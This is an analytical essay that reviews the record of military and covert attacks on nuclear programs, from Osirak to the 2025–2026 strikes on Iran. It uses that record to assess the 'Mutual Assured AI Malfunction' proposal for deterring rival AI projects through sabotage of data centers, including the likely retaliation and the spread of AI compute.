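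International sympathy may have helped discourage Iraq from retaliating after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, though Iraq's war with Iran was already a strong reason for restraint. Syria received hardly any sympathy when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and it did not retaliate either, which suggests that international condemnation of the attack was not the deciding factor.

Iraq kept admitting inspectors after the IAEA's board and General Conference condemned the 1981 raid on Osirak. Neither body had condemned the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites when Iran restricted inspections. A condemnation might therefore have made it easier for Iranian officials to defend cooperation with the agency. But the difference may have other causes, since Iraq let inspectors in partly to deceive them and Iran had security reasons to keep them out.

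A credible guarantee against another attack would have helped both governments most, but neither received one. The closest was Israel's 1985 promise not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities. Israel told the IAEA then that safeguards provided evidence that a facility was peaceful. In 2025 it bombed Natanz, which was under safeguards.

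## What the cases show when they are counted

After Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps set out to collect every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941. They counted 16 through 2007, all against the programs of four governments: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Only two, on Osirak and al-Kibar, came in peacetime. A sample like this can suggest when states attack and whether attacking gains them time, but it is a poor guide to how the next target will respond.

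### What counts as an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps count any use of force by a state against facilities connected with a nuclear weapons program, if the attacker meant to delay a bomb. This definition excludes the killing of scientists, on which Jordan and Whitlark have separate data. It also depends on motive, which is often unclear. Fuhrmann and Kreps include Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant at Bushehr, although Fuhrmann describes the raids as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

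The total depends on which attacks are counted. Braut-Hegghammer's brief for the Belfer Center counted only three "discriminate" attacks by 2011, on the Norwegian heavy water plant, Osirak and al-Kibar. It excluded the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War, in which nuclear sites were a few targets among many. The figure of two peacetime strikes omits American missile attacks on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, presumably because the conflict with Iraq had never really ended.

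### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analyzed the years 1941 to 2000. They included strikes that governments seriously considered and then dropped, so that they could compare programs that drew a threat with the many that did not. Three things made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking:

- it had already fought the other state;
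- the other state was highly autocratic;
- the two had divergent foreign policy interests.

Every non-nuclear state on Fuhrmann's list of targets was undemocratic, though several democracies had built or considered building a bomb. He thinks Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Israel and Iran fired on each other's territory twice in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear program in June 2025. That sequence fits their theory, but the theory only partly explains the timing, since Iran had been an autocracy and a rival for decades. Iran's technical progress probably mattered too. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold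 Capability?* finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025.

### Whether attacks gained time

In a second study, published in 2011, Fuhrmann and Kreps asked whether the 16 attacks had delayed a bomb. They found that the two peacetime raids caused a modest delay and that attacks were less successful in wartime, when attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

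Fuhrmann and Kreps describe two ways an attack can delay a program. The attacker can destroy a site the program depends on, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria, or frighten off suppliers. As an example of the second, they cite France's withdrawal from Iraq after the Osirak strike, though France had already been trying to limit the fuel it supplied.

Neither route looked promising against Iran in 2012. Its plants were scattered, it might have had secret ones, it needed little foreign help, and it had the engineers to rebuild quickly. This forecast was only partly right. Dispersal did not protect Iran's known enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran has not visibly repaired them. But the attackers lost track of the enriched uranium, and Iran may be delaying repairs because it expects any repaired plant to be bombed again.

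The 2011 study also found that the attacks that gained time came well before the target was close to a weapon, which is when an attacker has the weakest legal case.

Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, surveyed attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical programs and came to a harsher conclusion, that limited strikes were generally ineffective. Often the target state was not going to get the weapon anyway, so a strike could destroy everything it aimed at without causing any delay. He argues that this was true of Germany in the Second World War, Iraq in 1993 and 1998, and Sudan, where the United States bombed a factory in 1998 on thin evidence of chemical weapons work.

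Better intelligence would help, but its record is poor. In July 1949 the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb before mid-1951, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. With errors that large, an attacker will struggle to tell whether a raid has delayed its rival's bomb by two years.

The other problem is that targets learn from earlier attacks. Reiter argues that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all dispersed or hid their nuclear facilities after Osirak. As early as 1993, the US Air Force opposed bombing North Korea because it might not know where all the country's facilities were.

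These scholars disagree partly over how much delay counts as success. Reiter asks whether an attack substantially delayed a weapon, while Fuhrmann and Kreps also give credit for a small delay. They also disagree about facts. Fuhrmann writes that the 1993 missile attack on the Zaafaraniyah plant significantly curtailed Iraq's work on electromagnetic enrichment, but Reiter says the program was dormant by then. Both could be right if the plant was idle but usable, because the missiles would then have destroyed capacity that Iraq was not using.

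*The Begin Doctrine* (2018), from the Israeli think tank INSS, supports the Israeli raids but accepts that destroying a reactor delays a determined government's bomb by a few years at most, and that an attack can sometimes speed up the effort. Over attacks, Reiter prefers pledges not to invade in exchange for large concessions on weapons. Petrovics's *The Right Tool* (2021) gives this approach some statistical support. It finds that offers of lasting cooperation are most likely to stop a weapons program, and that some of the most prominent coercive policies are most likely to backfire. It also warns against treating all coercion as equally risky.

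### The wartime attacks

Most of the 16 attacks took place in three wars. British commandos failed in their attempt on the Norwegian heavy water plant in 1942, but later raids drove Germany to abandon the site. Nothing suggests that the attacks made Germany's leaders want a bomb more.

Iran's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980 was almost incidental. In 1977, when Iran and Israel were on good terms, Israel had proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, and Iran had declined. Days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets hit the reactor on their way home from another raid. They did little damage, and Iraq continued the project.

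Iraq's raids on Bushehr did much more harm, and the West German builders never came back, but Iran kept the project going. Russia took it over in the 1990s, and the plant began supplying electricity in 2011, 27 years after the first raid. A power station is a poor test of how much a government wants a bomb, but Bushehr shows how long a state may persist with an expensive project after losing the building and the supplier.

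In the Gulf War, the largest attempt, the coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites. Reiter says they generally hit their targets, while Fuhrmann says many bombs missed. The sites the coalition did not know about mattered more than its accuracy. The US General Accounting Office later concluded that the goal of eliminating these weapons was "not even approximated by the air campaign."

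Iraq's nuclear program ended after 1991, once inspectors could dismantle what the bombing had missed. The United States and Britain struck Iraq again in December 1998, but only one target, a store of machine tools useful for making centrifuges, seems to have been connected to nuclear work. Iraq then kept UN weapons inspectors out until 2002, even though it had no nuclear program left to hide. Shutting out inspectors is therefore weak evidence by itself that a state is building a bomb.

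### Why past restraint may mislead

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not retaliate after attacks on their nuclear programs, but these cases may understate the danger of striking a stronger state. Attackers chose the targets, and if they tend to strike where they expect a weak response, the record will contain mostly weak responses.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 20 states have nuclear programs, and half of them would answer a raid with war. A potential attacker can tell the two kinds apart 80 percent of the time, and strikes only those it thinks are safe to attack. It attacks ten states, of which eight do nothing and two go to war. Anyone who studied those ten raids would put the risk of war at 20 percent, but it would have been 80 percent among the ten states the attacker left alone.

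Governments appear to have weighed the likely military consequences when deciding whether to attack nuclear programs. In the early 1960s President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear plants, with options that included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. The United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994. According to Fuhrmann, it held back both times partly because of the likely military consequences. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, on what would follow an Osirak-style raid on the North: "they will be coming south." Israel, by contrast, bombed al-Kibar after advisers said Assad might not retaliate.

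The main evidence against this argument comes from Fuhrmann and Kreps, who found that the prospect of retaliation does not deter attackers. India's plans to bomb the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta do not easily fit a simple version of either view. Indira Gandhi approved a strike and then called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann gives fear of international condemnation as one reason. Cases like hers may help reconcile the statistics with the histories, because the data include strikes that governments considered but never carried out. Fear of the consequences may stop many of these strikes while doing little to stop governments from planning them.

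The wartime cases do not solve the problem. A state at war has less to fear from retaliation because its enemy is already attacking it. Also, none of the 16 governments on the list had nuclear weapons when its program came under attack.

Selection also distorts the evidence on acceleration, possibly in the opposite direction, because attackers tend to target governments that would have continued their programs anyway, as with the killing of scientists.

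### One case in three

Peacetime bombing campaigns have targeted three nuclear programs: Iraq's in 1981, Syria's in 2007 and Iran's in June 2025. Only Iraq's program clearly accelerated afterward, and three cases are too few to estimate how often bombing has that effect.

Suppose the true rate of acceleration is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of at least one acceleration in three campaigns is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is 0.8 percent. The chance of no more than one is (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)², which falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is 90.6 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for *p* therefore runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent, so the data are compatible with acceleration being either very rare or the usual result.

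Recoding a single case changes the estimate a lot. If Iraq would have started a secret program even without the raid, the count is zero accelerations in three cases, and the interval is 0 to 71 percent. If Iran turns out to be enriching uranium in a tunnel faster than before, the count is two in three, and the interval is 9 to 99 percent. The estimate for retaliation is just as sensitive, since it also rests on one case in three: only Iran hit back promptly.

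Ten accelerations in 30 campaigns would narrow the interval to between 17 and 53 percent. At the rate since 1981, the other 27 campaigns would take about four centuries to occur.

Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes independent cases drawn at random. Israel chose all three targets, and Iran had studied what happened to Iraq. Counting the 16 earlier attacks separately would not help much, since Iraq's repeated raids on Bushehr all show how the same government reacted to the loss of the same plant.

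### The cases coded

The table lists retaliation separately from what each state did with its program. A question mark follows any seriously disputed entry, and the last column states what is disputed. The retaliation entry for the 1981 raid on Osirak has a question mark because Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* counts Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Dimona as delayed retaliation.

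In these cases, whether a state retaliated is a poor guide to whether it tried to rebuild its program. Neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated in peacetime, but only Iraq is known to have tried to rebuild.

| Attack | Retaliation | Program response | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian heavy water plant, 1942–1944 | Already at war | Tried to move the work to Germany | Whether Germany could have built a bomb anyway |
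| Osirak, 1980 | Already at war | Carried on | Whether Iran planned the raid |
| Osirak, 1981 | None at the time (?) | Hid and accelerated (?) | Meaning of the missiles fired at Dimona; what Iraq would have done without the raid |
| Bushehr, 1984–1988 | Already at war | Persisted; Russia finished the plant | Whether Iraq meant to stop a bomb |
| Iraqi sites, 1991 | Already at war | Hid the remains, then gave up (?) | How much the bombing contributed, compared with inspections |
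| Iraqi sites, 1993 and 1998 | None clearly linked | Little or no program left | Whether the 1993 attack cost Iraq anything |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | None | Gave up the reactor (?) | Why Syria kept 55 tons of fuel |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Cyberattacks on US banks (?) | Replaced machines and expanded | Whether the motive was Stuxnet or sanctions; length of the delay |
| Iranian scientists, 2010–2012 | Attacks on Israelis abroad (?) | Expanded | Whether Iran or Hezbollah was avenging someone else |
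| Natanz factory, July 2020 | None clearly linked | Began a deeper replacement | Whether the new site will also enrich uranium |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | Small bomb in New Delhi (?) | Accelerated, to 20 percent (?) | Who planted the bomb; whether the law would have passed anyway |
| Natanz plant, April 2021 | None clearly linked | Accelerated, to 60 percent | Whether Iran would have done this later |
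| Iran, June 2025 | Missiles at Israel and one US base | Stopped known enrichment (?), restricted inspectors, dug deeper | Whether Iran is enriching in secret |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Attacks across the Gulf; Hormuz closed | No known repairs; more tunneling | Whether the nuclear strikes had much to do with the retaliation |
| Gulf data centers, 2026 | None clearly linked | Amazon moved customers; the UAE kept building and planned to disperse | How much of the disruption came from the wider war |

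## The case for threatening AI projects with sabotage, and the dispute over retaliation

No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to stop it, though writers on AI risk have discussed the idea for years. Since March 2025 the debate has centered on *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes a system of threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Both sides often merge two questions: whether the threat would deter a government, and what that government would do if a rival carried it out. The nuclear cases provide much more evidence on the second.

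### From burning chips to bombing data centers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long used the destruction of the world's GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, as an example of a "pivotal act," by which he means a single act large enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI. In the online discussion *What about the “Task AGI” and “pivotal act” stuff?*, one participant recalls suggesting to people at MIRI that they use AI to make billions of dollars instead, and being told that the act had to be much bigger. Yudkowsky has said that he does not advocate burning the chips and that he chose the example to show how much power a pivotal act would take. He therefore did not need to consider how the chips' owners would respond.

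In a 2023 article in Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. If a country outside the agreement broke the ban, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," as quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis. Yudkowsky accepted that this could lead to war, and wrote that nuclear-armed countries should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. Readers who share that expectation will think the strikes are justified even if they provoke retaliation, while support from those who doubt it may depend on how likely retaliation is.

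The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed would enforce an international agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each rival state decides for itself when a project has become too dangerous, as Israel did before it bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could produce weapons that overwhelm every rival and perhaps defeat nuclear deterrence. They argue that because rivals would have no way to enforce a promise of peaceful use once the state had superintelligence, they would treat a project nearing that point as a threat to their survival.

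In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how a small lead might become decisive. In what they call an intelligence recursion, AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, at machine speed and with little human supervision. The developer could pull far ahead in months or lose control of the resulting systems. Even its allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

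The next premise is that rivals can stop such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja describe advanced AI development as an exposed target, with billions of dollars' worth of hardware in hot, enormous buildings that are hard to put underground, and remarkably lax security at most companies. A worried state could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

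The target is supposed to foresee this and hold back. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe the reasoning for a race that the United States is leading. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, while the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. Both would therefore accept slower progress that preserves the balance of power. This depends on China having more at stake than the United States. If Americans also saw winning the race as a matter of survival, they would have much less reason to back down.

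MAIM's supporters recommend that governments discuss which projects would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. Some critics say that the original paper mixes a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast that rivals will sabotage each other could be correct even if encouraging sabotage would be a mistake.

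### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, then all at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published an early critique in March 2025. They argued that a government loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply to the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, so a government that avoided those could keep the rest of its program. That is a good answer if the attacker can tell from outside which methods a program is using and has the discipline to attack only the riskiest.

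They also say that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race, because that government would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. This may be true, but the spending would only slow the project down, and in making this argument they concede that the threat might not deter the government.

Abecassis, writing for himself and not for MIRI as a whole, doubts that sabotage would be reliable enough. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and an attacker would struggle to reach hardware owned by many organizations. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going more slowly. He argues that if sabotage only delays a project, the attacker will also need to threaten broader punishment.

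Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a government values a restrained AI program at 1, dominance at 10 and a wrecked program at 0. Racing is then a good bet if it has more than a 10 percent chance of success, so the threat deters only if sabotage would stop the project at least 90 percent of the time. Now suppose that a failed bid also brings punishment, which leaves the government at −10. With a chance of success *s*, racing is worth

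10*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 20*s* − 10,

which exceeds 1 only when *s* is above 55 percent. Sabotage that works 45 percent of the time is now enough. Punishment can thus rescue a threat that rests on unreliable sabotage. But it means attacking the rival's wider economy or armed forces, which gives the rival far more reason to fight.

The target of a threat also has to know what to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none dramatic enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, would probably take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and act. They also argue that a vague threat can work, citing statements by American generals that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure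 with nuclear weapons, a threshold no rival seems eager to test.

Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same policy as an argument against MAIM. They note that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war if it sabotaged an American AI project with such an attack. The example helps MAIM's critics more than its supporters, because if a vague American threat protects the power grid, it could also protect data centers, at least once Washington made clear that it considered them just as important.

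It is also unclear whether any government believes the premises. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, falling behind in AI would be damaging but survivable, and China would have less reason to risk a war over it. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats the idea of a disarming strike against a rival's superintelligence project as an example of hype.

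The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that might tempt a state to strike first in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) concludes from their work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for MAIM's supporters, who need governments to take superintelligence seriously enough to make credible threats, because the same belief could persuade a government to attack early or to race harder.

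### What the target might do after an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja say critics misjudge MAIM by comparing it with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear reply. They write that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would attack an AI project for being dangerous rather than in response to an earlier attack. They add that the target would not need to be able to identify the saboteur, since the risk of losing the project could deter by itself.

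This answers the objection that a saboteur's threat is less certain than a nuclear reply. It does not answer Wildeford and Delaney's other objection, that the target may retaliate. Even an attack that ends an AI project may start a war, and fear of that war may keep the saboteur from attacking.

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says he thinks that American and Chinese nuclear weapons would do much to discourage a large open attack on either country's AI infrastructure. A nuclear response to smaller or more ambiguous attacks would be implausible, though neither side could be sure where the threshold was. A secret attacker may also expect to escape blame. But Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may do too little damage to be worth the trouble.

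In his view, retaliation in kind would be a weak deterrent because a country losing the AI race might accept damage to its own program in exchange for damage to the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse. Iran faced a similar imbalance in 2012 because it had no American centrifuges to sabotage, and it is the leading suspect in attacks on banks and an oil company. A country whose data centers were attacked might likewise choose targets outside the AI industry.

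In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman worries about attacks on private AI companies. A foreign government that poisoned a company's data, or coerced or killed its leading scientists, might consider this industrial sabotage, while Washington might see a serious provocation. The United States has not declared which AI companies or data centers it would defend as national assets. Rehman calls this a potentially dangerous gap in deterrence, since an adversary could attack one without knowing that the United States would defend it.

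The target could also mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that the United States probably could not tell whether long-range Chinese missiles aimed at its data centers carried nuclear warheads. China might avoid such a strike for that reason. If it did strike, the United States would have to choose a response before it knew whether the missiles were nuclear.

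Delaney, who wrote the earlier critique with Wildeford, is unusual in estimating separately whether China would attack and whether the United States would give way. His rough probabilities are:

- 70 percent that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless;
- 60 percent that, if so, it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage;
- 60 percent that the United States would then back down and not risk a world war.

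Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. They also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney says the steps influence each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Still, under these estimates much depends on the target, because serious sabotage fails to produce restraint 40 percent of the time.

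Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might back down. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to limit its own program in return. An American president could also say the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. Israel's silence gave Assad a similar way out in 2007. But Assad controlled the press and was hiding an illegal reactor, whereas a major attack on American companies would be hard to conceal because their shareholders and customers would want an explanation.

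On the other side, Delaney mentions that some leaders would see any concession as weakness, and that AI work could continue in hardened underground data centers or across many scattered ones. In that case, the target would neither retaliate nor give way. Iran did this with its nuclear program for about two years after Stuxnet.

Rehman and his RAND colleagues called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive," and warned that rivals who could not judge each other's progress might end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival who sabotages its project is acting in self-defense. Begin also called the bombing of Osirak self-defense, but every member of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to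 understand the danger. The council did not condemn the bombing of Iran in June 2025, but the American veto explains that better than a change in norms does. A government that has just lost its data centers is also unlikely to be calmed by the argument that it was the aggressor.

Their reply to the warning about a hair trigger is more persuasive. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM is at least an attempt to manage the danger with clearer limits and inspections. But a standing threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to hide its work, which makes intelligence about rivals worse.

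### What the nuclear precedents support

The participants draw on nuclear history in different ways, and much of it concerns the Cold War instead of attacks on nuclear programs.

| Author | Precedent | Use in the argument | How well the record supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | American action against Iran's nuclear program | A model for stopping a dangerous project early | Partly: known enrichment stopped, but a wider war followed |
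| Abecassis | Stuxnet | Sabotage reaches only part of a program | Well, though its makers wanted to stay hidden |
| Wildeford and Delaney | Mutual assured destruction | Clear warning and certain retaliation made it work; MAIM has neither | Well, but MAIM threatens a different kind of attack |
| Mazarr | Mutual assured destruction | Peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it | Well |
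| Rehman | Detection of the first Soviet bomb test, 1949 | Rivals may not notice a decisive advance in AI | Well: the test came about four years before the date the CIA thought most probable |

Hendrycks and Khoja published their comparison with Iran in September 2025, three months after the first American strikes and five months before the second war. At the time, the strikes looked like successful preemption, and Iran's response looked token. Iran still has no known working enrichment plant, so the comparison supports the claim that force can halt visible work. It gives less support to the claim that threats produce restraint, because Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent despite two decades of threatened attack.

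Iran's restraint is one important point in favor of the threat. It apparently halted its dedicated weapons program in 2003, partly because it feared an attack, and it had not built a bomb by the time the bombing began. That resembles what Hendrycks and Khoja want, a rival that keeps a large program but stays away from the most dangerous step. But Iran's enemies attacked anyway, because they thought it was getting too close to a bomb. A country that stopped just short of a recursion could also be attacked, and if it expected that, it would have less reason to stop there.

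Iran is also a poor precedent because it had no nuclear weapons, and neither did any other state whose program was attacked. The closest precedent for a strike between the United States and China is the attack on China's nuclear plants that Kennedy considered but never ordered, and China had not yet tested a bomb at the time. MAIM assumes that a great power would risk attacking a nuclear-armed rival's program, but the nuclear record contains no case of this.

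Abecassis writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. His figure is sound, since the roughly 1,000 machines that Iran replaced were 11.5 percent of its peak total. The attackers were trying to make the damage look like bad engineering, so an open attack might have broken more. Secrecy also creates a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if other communication fails, early sabotage can itself show a rival that it has crossed a line. Iran missed any such signal from Stuxnet for months because it was blaming its own engineers. Developers would probably notice a spoiled training run sooner, but they might still blame a bug.

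Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis, and Wildeford and Delaney all leave out Iraq. This is a serious omission, because Iraq is the clearest case of a government that responded to an attack by hiding its work. Iraq also tests the hope of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. After the raid on Osirak, Iraq kept admitting inspectors in order to deceive them. Iran shut most inspectors out after it was attacked in June 2025. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections only after it lost a war in 1991, and Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in 2015 mainly to escape sanctions.

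Iraq's history also weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a government that hid or fortified its AI projects after repeated warnings would confirm that it was belligerent. A government may also hide its work because someone has just attacked it, and Iraq shut out inspectors after 1998 even though it had no nuclear program left to hide. An attacker who treats every bunker as proof of a bid for dominance could take the target's response to the first attack as a reason for a second.

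### Proposals that do without the threat

Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy that would reject MAIM. The United States could instead threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them and conceal their progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. The United States could still win the race under this strategy, which is the outcome China would fear.

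Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a gentler alternative to MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He argues that the United States and China should formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, keep up with each other's progress and prepare their societies for AI-related disasters. He also wants them to disperse and protect their AI infrastructure so that neither could expect to gain much from a surprise attack. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, which fits his plan better than it fits MAIM. He accepts that the calculation could change if one breakthrough did threaten a decisive lead.

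Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States, without slowing its AI progress, to make its AI industry hard to cripple and so remove the temptation to attack it. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side's projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily fortified race would invite panic. Iran's plant at Fordow gives this warning some support, because its depth did not prevent an attack and the United States used its heaviest bombs there. But Iran had begun Fordow in secret and could not threaten the American homeland, so the case is weak evidence about a nuclear power that protected its data centers openly.

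A promise not to attack would cost less than building bunkers, but Mazarr concedes that the United States and China do not trust each other enough for promises alone to work. Israel's 1985 promise to spare peaceful nuclear facilities did not protect Natanz.

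## How AI compute differs from a reactor or an enrichment plant

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed their programs, and each kept its most important work at a few state-owned sites. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and their AI compute is spread across more sites, many of them privately owned. American companies could replace lost chips faster than Iraq could replace a reactor, as long as the chip factories survived. These differences make retaliation more likely than it was in 1981 or 2007, and an attack less likely to end the program.

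| Feature | Bombed nuclear programs | AI compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to retaliate | No nuclear weapons | Both leading states have them |
| Money | State budgets | Close to $1 trillion a year, mostly from companies |
| Sites | One main target in Iraq and in Syria, about six in Iran | Well over 86 worldwide |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly five American companies |
| Civilian use | Small or disputed | Most of it |
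| Denial | Easy only if the site was secret | Hard after a strike, easier after hidden sabotage |

### The power to hit back

A nuclear-armed target can threaten its attacker with far more than Saddam or Assad could. It also has more ways to respond short of war. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) says that China accounts for about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and that more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials originates there. China could therefore respond to an attack by withholding supplies.

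Israel may have chosen to attack Iraq and Syria partly because they were too weak to retaliate, so their restraint is poor evidence of how a great power would respond. But the attacker in an American-Chinese conflict would have nuclear weapons too, which gives the target a reason for caution. The threat of nuclear weapons may not be enough to prevent retaliation. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israel, which was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, while at war with the United States, which certainly had them.

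### Money, owners and users

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, projects that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The highest estimate for Saddam's entire secret program is $10 billion. As of late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by five American companies, though that total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

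A government with that much at stake has a strong reason to rebuild, but most of the money comes from private investors, who can leave. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the same five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly depend on lenders. After a strike, lenders and insurers might refuse to pay for another large target, as one London developer did in the Gulf. Saddam could order his engineers to continue, but an American president would probably have to offer guarantees or public money.

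The same five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The five best-equipped developers of leading models together probably used less than half of the total, and much of the rest runs search engines, advertising and other companies' software. An attack on a large data center would therefore hurt many businesses that had nothing to do with the project the attacker feared. This would make the attack harder to justify and the public angrier. The chips used for other work also give the target a large reserve that it could take over in an emergency.

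Ownership also affects how easily a victim can deny an attack. Assad could hide the destruction of a reactor that few Syrians knew existed. When drones hit Amazon's Gulf sites, the company spoke vaguely of "objects" but could not hide the outage from its customers. A company that lost only an internal training run could keep quiet for longer, and might want to because admitting the loss would expose poor security.

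### Where the chips are

In September 2026, Epoch AI's database of AI data centers covered 86 sites, which together held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. An attacker that destroyed all of them would leave more than half of the global total intact.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the data center's working chips equal 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing power.

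Even Colossus 2 is a small part of total AI compute, whereas Osirak was nearly all of Iraq's route to plutonium. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 would then hold about 2 percent of it.

But data centers are harder to hide than centrifuges. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power by counting the cooling units visible from space, and ruled out one group of buildings because it had too few. A hidden enrichment hall gives off much less heat than a data center. The largest sites are also growing a little faster than total compute. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, attackers will find a larger share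 of the world's compute at fewer sites.

### How long replacement would take

Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips is *S* and doubles every *T* months. Without an attack, it would reach *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* months, so the factories would add

*S* × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1).

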